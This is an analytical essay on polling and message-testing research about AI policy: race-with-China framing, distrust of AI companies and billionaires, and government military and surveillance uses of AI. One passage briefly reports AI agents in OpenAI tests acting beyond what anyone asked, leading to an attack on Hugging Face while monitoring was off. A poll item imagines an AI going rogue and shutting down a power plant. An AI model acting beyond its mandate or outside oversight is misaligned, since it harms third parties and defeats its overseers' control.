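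On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order and says it was meant to improve public opinion of the technology. The order's statement of purpose credits American scientists with founding the field and promises "limitless opportunities". It doesn't mention China or any danger, but it presents AI as a national achievement, which makes slowing it down look like holding back the nation.

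The renaming is a rare case of equivalence framing in the debate about AI, because the order defines the new name as covering the same systems as the old one. The new name may not improve anyone's opinion of AI. "Super" sounds better than "artificial", but it also suggests a machine more powerful than people, which many people fear. A pollster could test the effect by using the old name with half of a sample and the new name with the other half.

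The new name also blurs the meaning of a term that safety campaigners need. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists reserve the term for AI far beyond today's systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of such systems, but people who use the term as the government does could mistake this for a ban on chatbots.

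### When people hear both sides

Most of the message tests described so far gave people only one side of the argument. In politics, people also hear the other side, and AI companies can pay for election advertising to make sure they do. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this situation, known as competitive framing, in experiments published in 2007. Using arguments about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, they varied how many arguments people saw and which side the arguments came from. Messages often had less effect when people saw both sides, but some still had an effect, and the quality of an argument mattered more than how often people saw it.

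A safety message can still be working even if support is no higher than it would be with no messages at all. Suppose 60 percent of people support mandatory safety tests if they read nothing, 68 percent do after a safety message, 52 percent after a message about China, and 60 percent after both. People who read both messages are no more supportive than people who read nothing, but they are 8 points more supportive than people who read only about China. The second comparison should matter more to a campaigner whose opponents are already advertising, because support would be 52 percent if she ran no safety message.

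The best-known experiment on messages about an American race with China comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, published the full results, and Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the two countries were beginning an AI arms race. A comparison group read nothing else, while the others read one of three short news articles:

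- **Nationalist.** The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **Risk.** The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The arms race could increase the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

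Participants then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Its readers were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off, because many people will otherwise support both policies.

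The nationalist article's small effect is poor evidence that the race frame is weak, because the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The success of the risk article is uncertain too, since Hawking's article gave the same warning of war and had no such effect. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking in 2018, or the result may be a fluke, since testing three articles on two statements meant six comparisons, any of which could have shown an effect by chance. The experiment also concerned military spending rather than safety rules for companies.

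Newer experiments test related questions. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation, but they were not told that a rival might gain from the rules. Stone's British experiment mentioned China but measured support for developing AI at home. There seems to be no randomized test in which Americans read a safety message, a race message, both or neither, and then say whether they support a specific law.

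### What the polls ask people to give up

Polls that ask about the race in different ways give very different impressions of how much Americans care about it. RAND and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead. The AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times had people rate several goals separately. The Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times made them choose between two goals, as did the Change Research poll described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

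| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew, June 2026, 3,488 adults | Importance of the US being the world's leader in AI | 43% extremely or very; 22% not too or not at all |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, adults | Importance of competing with China | Slightly under half extremely or very |
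| AP-NORC, October 2026, adults | Importance of keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 extremely or very |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, 1,277 adults | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safety; 23% staying ahead |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority in favor |

RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. The answers to its question don't show that, because people could rate leadership a 10 without giving up anything else. Change Research asked about a trade-off in its March 2025 survey. A majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

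Most people put safety first when they have to choose. The Reuters/Ipsos question made safety fairly easy to choose, since few people oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly" and the alternative did not name China. When Change Research named China in its question, more Republicans still favored regulation than opposed it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference, but the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who want limits on AI, sponsored the poll.

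Answering a forced-choice question is still very different from hearing the race frame argued well. The pollster presents safety and leadership as alternatives, whereas Trump claims that leadership brings safety. The poll also mentions China's lead only as an abstract possibility, while an advertisement could show Chinese missiles, quote a general and name the senator who voted for the rules. Some of the 73 percent might change their minds after seeing it, but the poll cannot show how many.

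Republicans and older people seem most open to that argument. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said American leadership was extremely or very important. The age gap was larger, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

Most Americans also don't share Trump's view that the United States is ahead of China. Only 12 percent told Pew that it was more advanced, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and 33 percent weren't sure. "Stay ahead" is therefore an odd slogan for much of the audience. People who think China already leads may want to catch up, or they may have concluded that being behind does little harm.

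### Three replies

In Engagious's dial tests, conservatives were more concerned than liberals that other countries, especially China, would gain control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. There may have been only a handful of them, and the opposing script they heard was weak, so the tests don't show how persuasive the safety script would be against a strong argument about China.

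Safety advocates have tried to answer the race frame by calling safety the way to win. On September 29, 2026, several technology executives joined Trump in signing a voluntary accord to develop AI safely while preserving America's technological advantage. "We can win safely", Amodei said there, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, outside assessments and independent board committees. Mark Zuckerberg said these measures would assure customers that the technology worked as intended, which makes safety part of a good product.

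This reply suits a patriotic audience, and it got Trump to sign the accord. But anyone who uses it concedes that winning is the goal, so it supports safety measures only as long as they cause little delay. Seventeen days before the accord, Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, but the published terms include no commitment to do so.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in 2018 that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. A government that hears its rival promise dominance has a reason to hurry and to spend less time on safety. Its haste then confirms the rival's fears. Talk of a race also makes it harder for the two sides to discuss risks they share. On this view, a campaigner who says "we can win safely" makes safety harder to achieve by reinforcing the idea of a race.

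Later writers agree with much of this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story may misrepresent what China is trying to do with AI, and that it crowds out useful policy in both countries. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university research center, says that calling the relationship a race will reinforce mistrust, though a Chinese institution has an interest in reducing American rivalry. However, governments may race for money and military power, whatever words they use. If so, a campaigner who avoids the word "race" gives up a persuasive argument and has little effect on Chinese policy.

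Export controls are a second answer. Limiting China's access to advanced chips could protect the United States' lead and give its companies time to be careful. Stronger controls were among the six safeguards that Engagious's participants supported, and they directly address the conservatives' worry about chips. In November 2026, the Commerce Department required data center operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get a license before exporting advanced American chips to customers there.

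A lead gives companies time, but controls do not make them use it for safety work. They could just as easily use it to build more powerful systems, and a president who thinks restraint would lose the race has no reason to stop them. Smugglers can also get chips past the controls. Business Standard reports that the US government was investigating possible chip smuggling when the new rule came out. The controls also show China that the United States wants to hold it back, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to build their own chips and distrust American safety proposals.

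A mutual agreement between the United States and China would most directly answer the fear of one-sided restraint, because it would bind both countries. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's American participants gave, on average, a 48 percent chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI follow human values. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

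But Xi also used such speeches to offer developing countries an alternative to Western systems, so his support for cooperation does not mean that he would accept limits on Chinese AI. Supporters of the race frame can also reasonably ask what happens if China hides a data center, so an agreement would need inspections or some other way to catch cheating. Asking for an agreement can also give opponents of regulation an excuse for delay. If campaigners say that the United States should restrain its companies only when China does the same, opponents can agree and leave American companies unregulated until there is a treaty. A campaign could avoid this by asking for domestic safety tests now and seeking a treaty only for measures that would make the United States lose its lead, such as a halt to development.

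## Can a message that challenges AI companies win broad support?

Supporters of the race frame treat American AI companies as national champions. Many safety campaigners want the public to see the same companies as the source of the danger, and framing theory suggests this will be hard. Their message conflicts with two ideas common in the United States and Britain: that businesses should be free to build what they like, and that new technology makes life better. In Entman's terms, the message is therefore incongruent and should stop spreading early. But people can hold those ideas and still distrust the firms that profit from them. In that case, criticism of AI companies might fit the culture well.

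### Free enterprise and distrust

Marc Andreessen's manifesto, one of the three texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared, is an example of the opposition that critics of AI companies face. Andreessen presents entrepreneurs as moving society forward, markets as "how we take care of people we don't know", and market success as a source of moral standing. He dismisses people who want caution as "Luddites" or "communists".

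Few voters seem to share his confidence. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none, while only 3 percent had a lot. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 percent of voters now think Big Tech threatens the country's future more than big government does, and 47 percent think the reverse. In 2019, 35 percent chose Big Tech and 58 percent chose big government. The share who gave neither answer fell from 7 percent to 1 percent, so a change in how Fox asked the question may explain some of the shift, but not most of it.

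A poll in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Seven in ten respondents said that Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power. The Little Tech Association commissioned the poll, and the roughly 200 technology companies it represents would probably gain from curbs on larger rivals.

British opinion of AI companies is also poor. Diffusion surveyed people on whether they viewed various institutions favorably or unfavorably, then subtracted the unfavorable share from the favorable share.

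| Institution | Net rating |
|---|---|
| Independent regulators | +26 |
| AI Security Institute | −8 |
| AI companies | −24 |
| US AI companies | −33 |

The AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. More than half of respondents had no opinion of it, so its low score mostly reflects obscurity. "Independent regulators" is a category, not an organization, so respondents had no particular failure to hold against it. A specific AI regulator with a track record might score lower than +26. Still, the ratings suggest that people dislike AI companies and like the idea of independent regulators, so a critic of the companies can propose a popular remedy.

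### The billionaire question

Diffusion has built a campaign strategy on this distrust and calls it "values, villain, vision". A speaker starts with shared values, blames a handful of American technology billionaires, and ends with a vision of strong, independent rules. Much of the case for choosing billionaires as the villain comes from one survey question. Given a choice between two goals, 63.5 percent of people preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1 percent preferred to support businesses and engineers so that the economy grows.

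| Party people intended to vote for | Restrain billionaires | Help business | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Green | 90% | 6% | 4% |

Majority support among Reform voters is striking for a slogan that sounds left-wing. Diffusion concludes that, of the frames it tested, only presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaires unites Green and Reform voters. But the question, as reported, doesn't mention AI, technology or regulation. A Reform voter who chose the first answer could have been thinking of newspaper owners or political donors. The word "unchecked" also makes the power sound illegitimate, and people who wanted both to restrain billionaires and to support engineers could choose only one. Respondents heard no arguments, so the result shows that they agreed with a statement, not that they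 were persuaded about AI policy.

The word "only" is doubtful too. In the same study, Diffusion sorted people into groups by their attitudes to AI, and a message calling for a stronger AI regulator did well in all of the main groups. One of those groups leans heavily toward the Greens and another toward Reform.

Diffusion came closer to measuring persuasion by asking respondents the same policy questions before and after telling them how favorably people view AI companies. Almost every group leaned further toward regulation the second time. But Diffusion does not describe a comparison group that answered twice without this information, so the change could also have come from everything else respondents heard during a long survey about AI.

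The billionaire question is useful for testing resonance because it does not mention AI, so it measures people's values separately from their views on AI. Researchers could ask it first, then randomly give people a warning about AI that blames billionaires or the same warning with no culprit. If the billionaire version works because it fits people's values, its advantage should be largest among those who wanted to rein in billionaires.

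### Five messages on a dial

Diffusion also ran a dial test, playing its survey respondents recordings of five messages about AI policy in random order. Respondents used a slider that started at 50, with higher numbers meaning a more persuasive message. Afterward, they gave each message an overall rating. In the table, a dash means the text of the study gives no figure for the whole sample.

| Message | What it called for | After 10 seconds | At the end | Rating afterward |
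|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | – | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers for the AI Security Institute to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Safeguards now, to keep AI under human control | 53.9 | 66.1 | – |
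| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach with clear rules based on risk | 62.5 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

According to Diffusion, the best messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. It argues that people can't see how different choices would lead to different results unless they know who is making the choices. The copyright message, which blamed American firms led by billionaires, produced the steepest rise in the test. The average score climbed 11.6 points in eight seconds when listeners heard "that's not progress; it's robbery". Scores for the regulator message rose most when it reached its remedy. Every group's score went up by at least 11 points within 12 seconds, and the gaps between groups narrowed.

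Five messages cannot show that the three-part structure made the difference, because the messages also covered different subjects. People may have liked the copyright message because they already agreed with it. In another part of the survey, 70 percent wanted restrictions on training AI with copyrighted work.

The messages also fit the pattern less well than Diffusion suggests. It says that only the innovation message lacked the values, villain and vision structure, so the long-term message must have had it, yet that message got the lowest scores while people were listening. The actor named in the regulator message was the regulator itself, a rescuer rather than a villain. And when the workers message accused global corporations of replacing British workers and sending the profits overseas, two groups' scores fell below 50. Diffusion interprets this as the villain "working as intended",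 because people were rejecting the future described. That may be so, but if rising and falling scores both count as evidence that an accusation worked, the dial can't show when one failed.

The hopeful innovation message had the highest initial score. Its score across the whole sample then fell from 68.7 to 67.1, so Diffusion overstates the change when it says that support "collapses on reflection", especially since the two scores come from different kinds of rating. Opinion changed more within groups, rising from 65 to 75 among people who were already optimistic about AI and falling from 64 to 61 among the most alarmed. Conservative voters rated the message 71.5 and Green voters 59.3. Most people didn't reject it, but a campaigner who wants support from several parties has good reason to avoid it.

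The long-term message showed the opposite pattern. The most alarmed group showed little interest while listening to it but rated it 77 afterward, far above the innovation message. A warning about losing control of AI may need more time than a short recording allows. But people in the focus groups had time to talk, and several still rejected the idea. One parent, Kirstie, called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000.

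Ferree's trade-off applies to the top-scoring message, because paying authors would not help keep AI under human control. The regulator message scored less than 3 points lower, and the powers it proposed would address the danger directly.

### Who gets the blame

Many AI safety arguments lack a culprit because of how they explain the danger, rather than because they are poorly written. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute faults AI laboratories for failing to take the danger seriously, but attributes the danger mainly to an arms race, strong economic incentives, and systems that pursue goals of their own. In the institute's account, the companies may gain power briefly, but they lose along with everyone else.

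The Distributed AI Research Institute puts more of the blame on people with power. It says that market demands and hype steer research away from what communities need, and that technology will keep reproducing inequality unless people organize against it. But it still blames a system of institutions and funding more than any particular firm. Andreessen's manifesto has clear targets, but they are the regulators and skeptics who stand in the way of companies.

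Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three texts treat the future of AI as nearly fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. This makes companies harder to blame, because if powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, a company that builds it has only done so before someone else would have. A campaigner who wants people to hold companies responsible has to describe AI development as a series of decisions that someone could have made differently.

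An impersonal account may still be closer to the truth. OpenAI failed to run its monitoring software during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, which fits a story about corporate negligence. But the agents also did something nobody had asked them to do, and a company with kinder executives could have the same problem. Competition makes the problem worse, because an executive who slows down for safety can lose customers to one who doesn't. Someone who thinks greed is the whole explanation may expect the danger to go away under new management, or once the companies have paid a large enough tax.

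However, companies are still responsible for their decisions, even if they face competition and don't fully understand the technology. They choose when to release a product and what to test first, and they lobby over the laws that set their incentives. A campaigner could say that companies are building systems they don't know how to control, that this could get people killed, and that the law should stop them until they can show otherwise. This message names an actor, a consequence and a remedy without claiming that anyone is wicked. Diffusion did not test a message like this against one about billionaires, so it's unclear how much support a campaigner would lose by leaving billionaires out.

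### What companies and their allies say in reply

AI companies have several answers to their critics besides the threat from China. Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, studied what organizations told the US government as it prepared its AI Action Plan. Private companies mostly favored American leadership and light regulation, but disagreed on much else.

Their most common argument is that rules will slow innovation. The best test of it is the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also includes the autonomous weapons question discussed earlier. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 American adults a briefing and arguments for and against the proposals, after experts from both sides had checked the material. The participants then rated how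 convincing each argument was and said whether they supported the proposals.

Between 59 and 69 percent of participants found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claims that too much caution would hurt innovation and that private companies can respond to risks faster than the government. Between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments for regulation convincing, so at least a third must have been convinced by arguments on both sides. In the end, 79 percent wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test before use, and 78 percent wanted the government to be able to audit them later.

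People can find the innovation argument reasonable and still support the rules. But because everyone heard both sides, the survey can't show how much the counterarguments reduced support. It may also overstate support for regulation, since an industry advertisement would not come with a balanced briefing. Opponents of regulation could win over Republicans more easily than the final figures suggest, because in an earlier round of the survey, more Republicans than Democrats found the arguments against regulation convincing.

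The innovation argument, stated plainly, also has more supporters than opponents. Toscano and Stone showed American voters a remark by David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, about helping American companies win by getting red tape "out of the way". The voters weren't told who had said it, and 35 percent agreed while 21 percent disagreed. A statement by Sam Altman about faster scientific progress did slightly better, with 38 percent agreeing and 18 percent disagreeing. More than 40 percent took no side on each statement, so these arguments may have room to gain support.

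Reassurance about jobs seems weaker. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 2,716 people in March 2026 how far they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry on two claims about AI. Distrust exceeded trust by 20 points on the claim that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, and by 41 points on the claim that it will not cause widespread job losses. These results combine distrust of the claims with distrust of the speakers. An economist or a nurse might be more convincing than a technology executive, so the jobs argument might be stronger than it looks.

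Companies also argue that Congress should stop states from regulating AI, a policy called preemption, because differing state laws would be hard to comply with. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which campaigns against preemption, reports that three of its polls in 2025 found overwhelming opposition to it in both parties.

Toscano and Stone ran a more useful test of preemption. They told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions, chosen at random, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support from both Trump and Harris voters. Republican candidates who favored preemption lost support in the states where Trump is strongest, but not elsewhere. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what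 would change their vote. The experiment also didn't test whether voters would accept preemption after hearing an executive explain the cost of following 50 different laws.

Another reply is to call critics "doomers", which presents them as gloomy or irrational without answering their argument. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the label works. It might work well against people who warn of extinction, which many already associate with science fiction, and poorly against a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot.

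### Could anger divide the parties?

Anger may help turn agreement into action, though the evidence is mixed. It could also tie the issue to one party, which would give the other party's supporters a reason to defend the companies.

Some messages about AI companies already help one party. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One example warned that "mega-corporations" would fire everyone and keep the profits, then promised new jobs, health care and protected housing at the expense of companies and billionaires. This is rare experimental evidence that attacking AI companies can change political opinion. But the experiments measured support for Democrats, so the videos may not have increased support for AI safety laws. If Republicans come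 to see criticism of AI companies as a Democratic tactic, a law that needs votes from both parties could become harder to pass.

Naming individuals carries a similar risk. In Diffusion's survey, 44 percent of Reform voters but only 3 percent of Green voters had a favorable view of Elon Musk. A message that attacks him by name would please Green voters and annoy many Reform voters, although both groups may dislike billionaires in general. Diffusion advises campaigners to lead with British control and investment, and to use "US tech billionaires" only when they need to move supporters to act.

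Americans' support for regulation shows little sign yet of splitting along party lines. The Maryland researchers found almost the same support for testing in 2025 (79 percent) as in 2024 (81 percent), even though the White House had come out against such rules. In a later survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the parties have diverged on whether AI is moving too fast and whether to pause it, so agreement on regulation may not last.

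Schneier argues in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the more important division is between populists and defenders of established institutions. In his view, Trump's order on AI served economic elites at the expense of the consumer protections that populists want. If he is right, criticism of AI companies could divide Republicans among themselves more than it divides them from Democrats. The results on preemption in the most Republican states fit that idea.

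### Rules or ownership?

A message can challenge AI companies by demanding that they follow rules or that somebody else own or control what they build. The evidence of broad support is much stronger for rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of Americans said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 percent disagreed. When Diffusion asked people in Britain to choose between two approaches, 78 percent chose giving the government power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, and 10 percent chose trusting companies to manage safety themselves.

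Support for legal penalties extends to the dangers that safety campaigners care most about. Toscano and Stone asked voters when an AI company should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent said it should if its AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent said it should if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent said it should if its AI gave a student wrong answers. Loss of control usually ranks below harm to children in surveys about which harms matter most, but here voters were almost equally likely to support penalties for either.

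Demands about money fall between demands for rules and demands for ownership. In the Blue Rose Research survey, 55 percent of Americans said technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 24 percent said they should earn whatever the market allows. Trump voters preferred the first option by 46 percent to 30. Some of the survey's other questions were more one-sided. One offered support for innovation "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US", an option few people would choose.

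There is less evidence on who the public thinks should control AI. People rated Diffusion's message that workers and unions should have a say almost as highly as the regulator message. Engagious found that both liberals and conservatives supported letting citizens decide about data centers. These proposals would give other people some control but keep the companies privately owned.

On public ownership, Blue Rose Research says that voters don't want the government to "run the industry". Its presentation includes no poll question about that, so this is the firm's interpretation. Participants in *California AI Compass*, a related opinion study, did connect AI's benefits with ownership. One said, "If you don't own the corporation, you're screwed." Someone with that complaint could support public ownership or could want shares in the company.

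Campaigners worried about catastrophe should also consider whether public ownership would reduce the risk. A public laboratory would face the same technical problem as a private one, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what people intend. It might have less reason to rush, since it wouldn't need to satisfy investors, but a government that believed it was in a race with China could push it just as hard as investors would.

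## Can a message that challenges the state win support?

Most of the popular ways to control AI companies give the government more power. People who want those rules may still doubt that the government would enforce them, or fear what officials would do with AI themselves. Those who think the state fails to protect people from AI want it to do more, while those who object to the state using AI for surveillance, war or political control want to limit what it does.

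### Wanting laws from a government people distrust

In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of American voters said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough. Voters who dislike the president might say the same about almost any subject, so some of the 57 percent may not have a firm view on AI policy.

In Diffusion's UK Compass survey, 85 percent of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10 percent preferred voluntary guidelines. Yet 80 percent distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48 percent who did not trust it at all. At least 65 percent must therefore have wanted stronger laws while distrusting the government's ability to control AI.

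Focus-group participants often explained their distrust by saying the industry had too much influence. Rory, an NHS clinician, said technology companies had written the governing Labour Party's position on AI. Chioma, a policy researcher, shared this suspicion but drew a hopeful conclusion from it. She said that only a government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become able to make them.

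Not everyone will react as she did. The study cites research by Bauhr and Grimes, covering more than 70 countries, which found that exposing problems without offering a remedy leads to resignation. A campaign that only tells people their ministers have sold out could make them less willing to act.

### Does distrust decide where worried voters go?

Diffusion claims that distrust determines which party worried voters move to. Those who still think the government can act move from Labour to the Greens, while those who have given up on it move to Reform UK. As evidence, the study compares four regions. The table shows the share of people who don't trust the government at all on AI, and the change in each party's support since the 2024 election, in percentage points. The study gives no Green figure for the North East.

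| Region | No trust at all | Reform UK | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | +11 | +11 |
| North East | 62% | +14 | – |
| Scotland | 51% | +21 | +3 |
| London | 34% | +7 | +12 |

London fits the claim, with little distrust and a small gain for Reform, but in the other three regions Reform gained less where distrust was higher. The correlation between distrust and Reform's gain is about 0.35 across all four regions but −0.99 without London. Neither correlation means much with so few regions, and a pattern that reverses when one region is removed is very weak evidence. Londoners also differ from people in the rest of the country in using AI more and being more excited about it. In the East Midlands, where distrust was highest, the Greens gained as much as Reform did.

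Diffusion also compares groups of voters with different attitudes to AI. Eighty-two percent of the "Pragmatic Sceptics" have used AI, and 40 percent now support the Greens. Only 31 percent of the "Disengaged Traditionalists" have tried AI, and they are moving toward Reform. But the Pragmatic Sceptics distrust the government too, and the groups differ in much besides trust. People also choose a party for reasons unrelated to AI, such as immigration. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare people who are equally worried about AI and otherwise similar, and see whether trust in government predicts which party they support.

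Diffusion's practical advice could still be right. It suggests that where distrust is high, campaigners should tell people "we will make them comply, and you will have recourse when they don't", rather than promise that AI "will be regulated responsibly". An experiment could easily compare the two promises.

### Specific safeguards and "more regulation"

In Engagious's dial tests, conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation after hearing about AI's present and future harms. They distrusted bureaucracy, so they were more receptive to specific safeguards than to "more regulation" in general. Liberals also liked the specific safeguards, but some feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

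The conservatives' preference for specific safeguards over "more regulation" may have little to do with how much government is involved. A "kill switch" puts the burden on the company, but another safeguard had the Department of Energy testing AI systems, which would give a federal agency more work. Perhaps people picture a specific safeguard as a limited task and "more regulation" as something that keeps growing. This is a guess, since the dial tests could not isolate the reason.

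Liberals' doubts are harder to answer, because a campaigner has to say who will enforce the rules and people don't trust any institution much. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 American adults that the polling firm Morning Consult ran for the think tank. Asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 percent each chose the military and AI companies, and a quarter weren't sure.

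### When the government is the one using AI

The same survey included questions about surveillance and weapons, during a dispute that put both in the news. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then ordered agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

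Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters two weeks later for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). It explained both sides of the dispute and asked voters whose position was closer to their own. The table combines results from the two surveys. The row on penalizing Anthropic covers only people who had heard of the dispute.

| Position | Survey | All | Democrats | Republicans |
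|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | ITIF | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution | ITIF | 70% | 74% | 71% |
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees | ITIF | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict military use | ITIF | 53% | 58% | 43% |
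| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach | ITIF | 50% | 57% | 39% |
| Aligned with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research | 47% | 78% | 14% |

The parties agree on the general principles, but the gap between them grows as the questions get closer to the dispute, from zero on the role of humans in lethal decisions to 64 points on Anthropic and Hegseth. Many Republicans who want limits on government surveillance apparently do not want to side with a company against their own party's defense secretary.

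However, the surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so the table cannot show how much difference Hegseth's name made. The administration also acted against Anthropic between the surveys, which may have hardened opinions. Researchers could separate these effects by describing the same dispute to all respondents but telling some that it involved Hegseth, others that it involved a Democratic official, and the rest no name at all.

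Trump voters who commented in the Change Research survey also commonly said that a company that takes government money should let the government use its product. On this view, the dispute is about keeping a bargain rather than about surveillance. Republicans also tend to favor defense work by AI companies. In a survey by EMI Research Solutions (2026), which supplies survey participants to researchers, 47 percent of Republicans favored such work and 19 percent opposed it, compared with 31 percent and 32 percent of all respondents.

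EMI recruited participants from several online panels, and support also varied widely between them, from 22 percent in one to 42 percent in another. A difference of a few points between two online polls on this subject could therefore come from the choice of panels.

The wording of some polls also favors Anthropic. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) reports praise for the company across party lines. But its question stated that Anthropic had refused to allow "mass surveillance of Americans" and that the government had then "blacklisted" it, without giving the government's reasons. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports another Morning Consult poll, in which 76 percent were concerned that AI could enable "unprecedented government surveillance". The sponsor was Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose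 president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the government's treatment of Anthropic.

Surveillance seems the more promising subject for campaigners who want support from both parties, because warrants are already part of American law. Nearly half of respondents to the ITIF survey, including 51 percent of Republicans, said the government should be allowed to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant. Support was weaker when the question offered safety as an alternative. Forty-five percent of Republicans said mass surveillance by AI was too dangerous, but 40 percent called it necessary.

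The dispute may have led some people to download Claude in support of Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time that week, and the market research firm Sensor Tower interpreted this as consumers siding with Anthropic. But downloading a free app takes little effort, and some people may have just been curious about a product in the news.

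### What people know about AI in war

Few Americans have followed the military's use of AI closely. In the ITIF survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) cites a September poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which only 8 percent had heard "a lot" about the use of AI in the war with Iran, though the article's other figures for that question add up to more than 100 percent. By then, a Defense Department official had credited xAI's Grok with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

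Because awareness is low, opinion could change in either direction. Jonathan Guyer, who worked on the September poll, thinks people would be shocked to learn that intelligence officers use the same AI that helps with homework. Some probably would be, but others might be reassured that the military has the latest technology.

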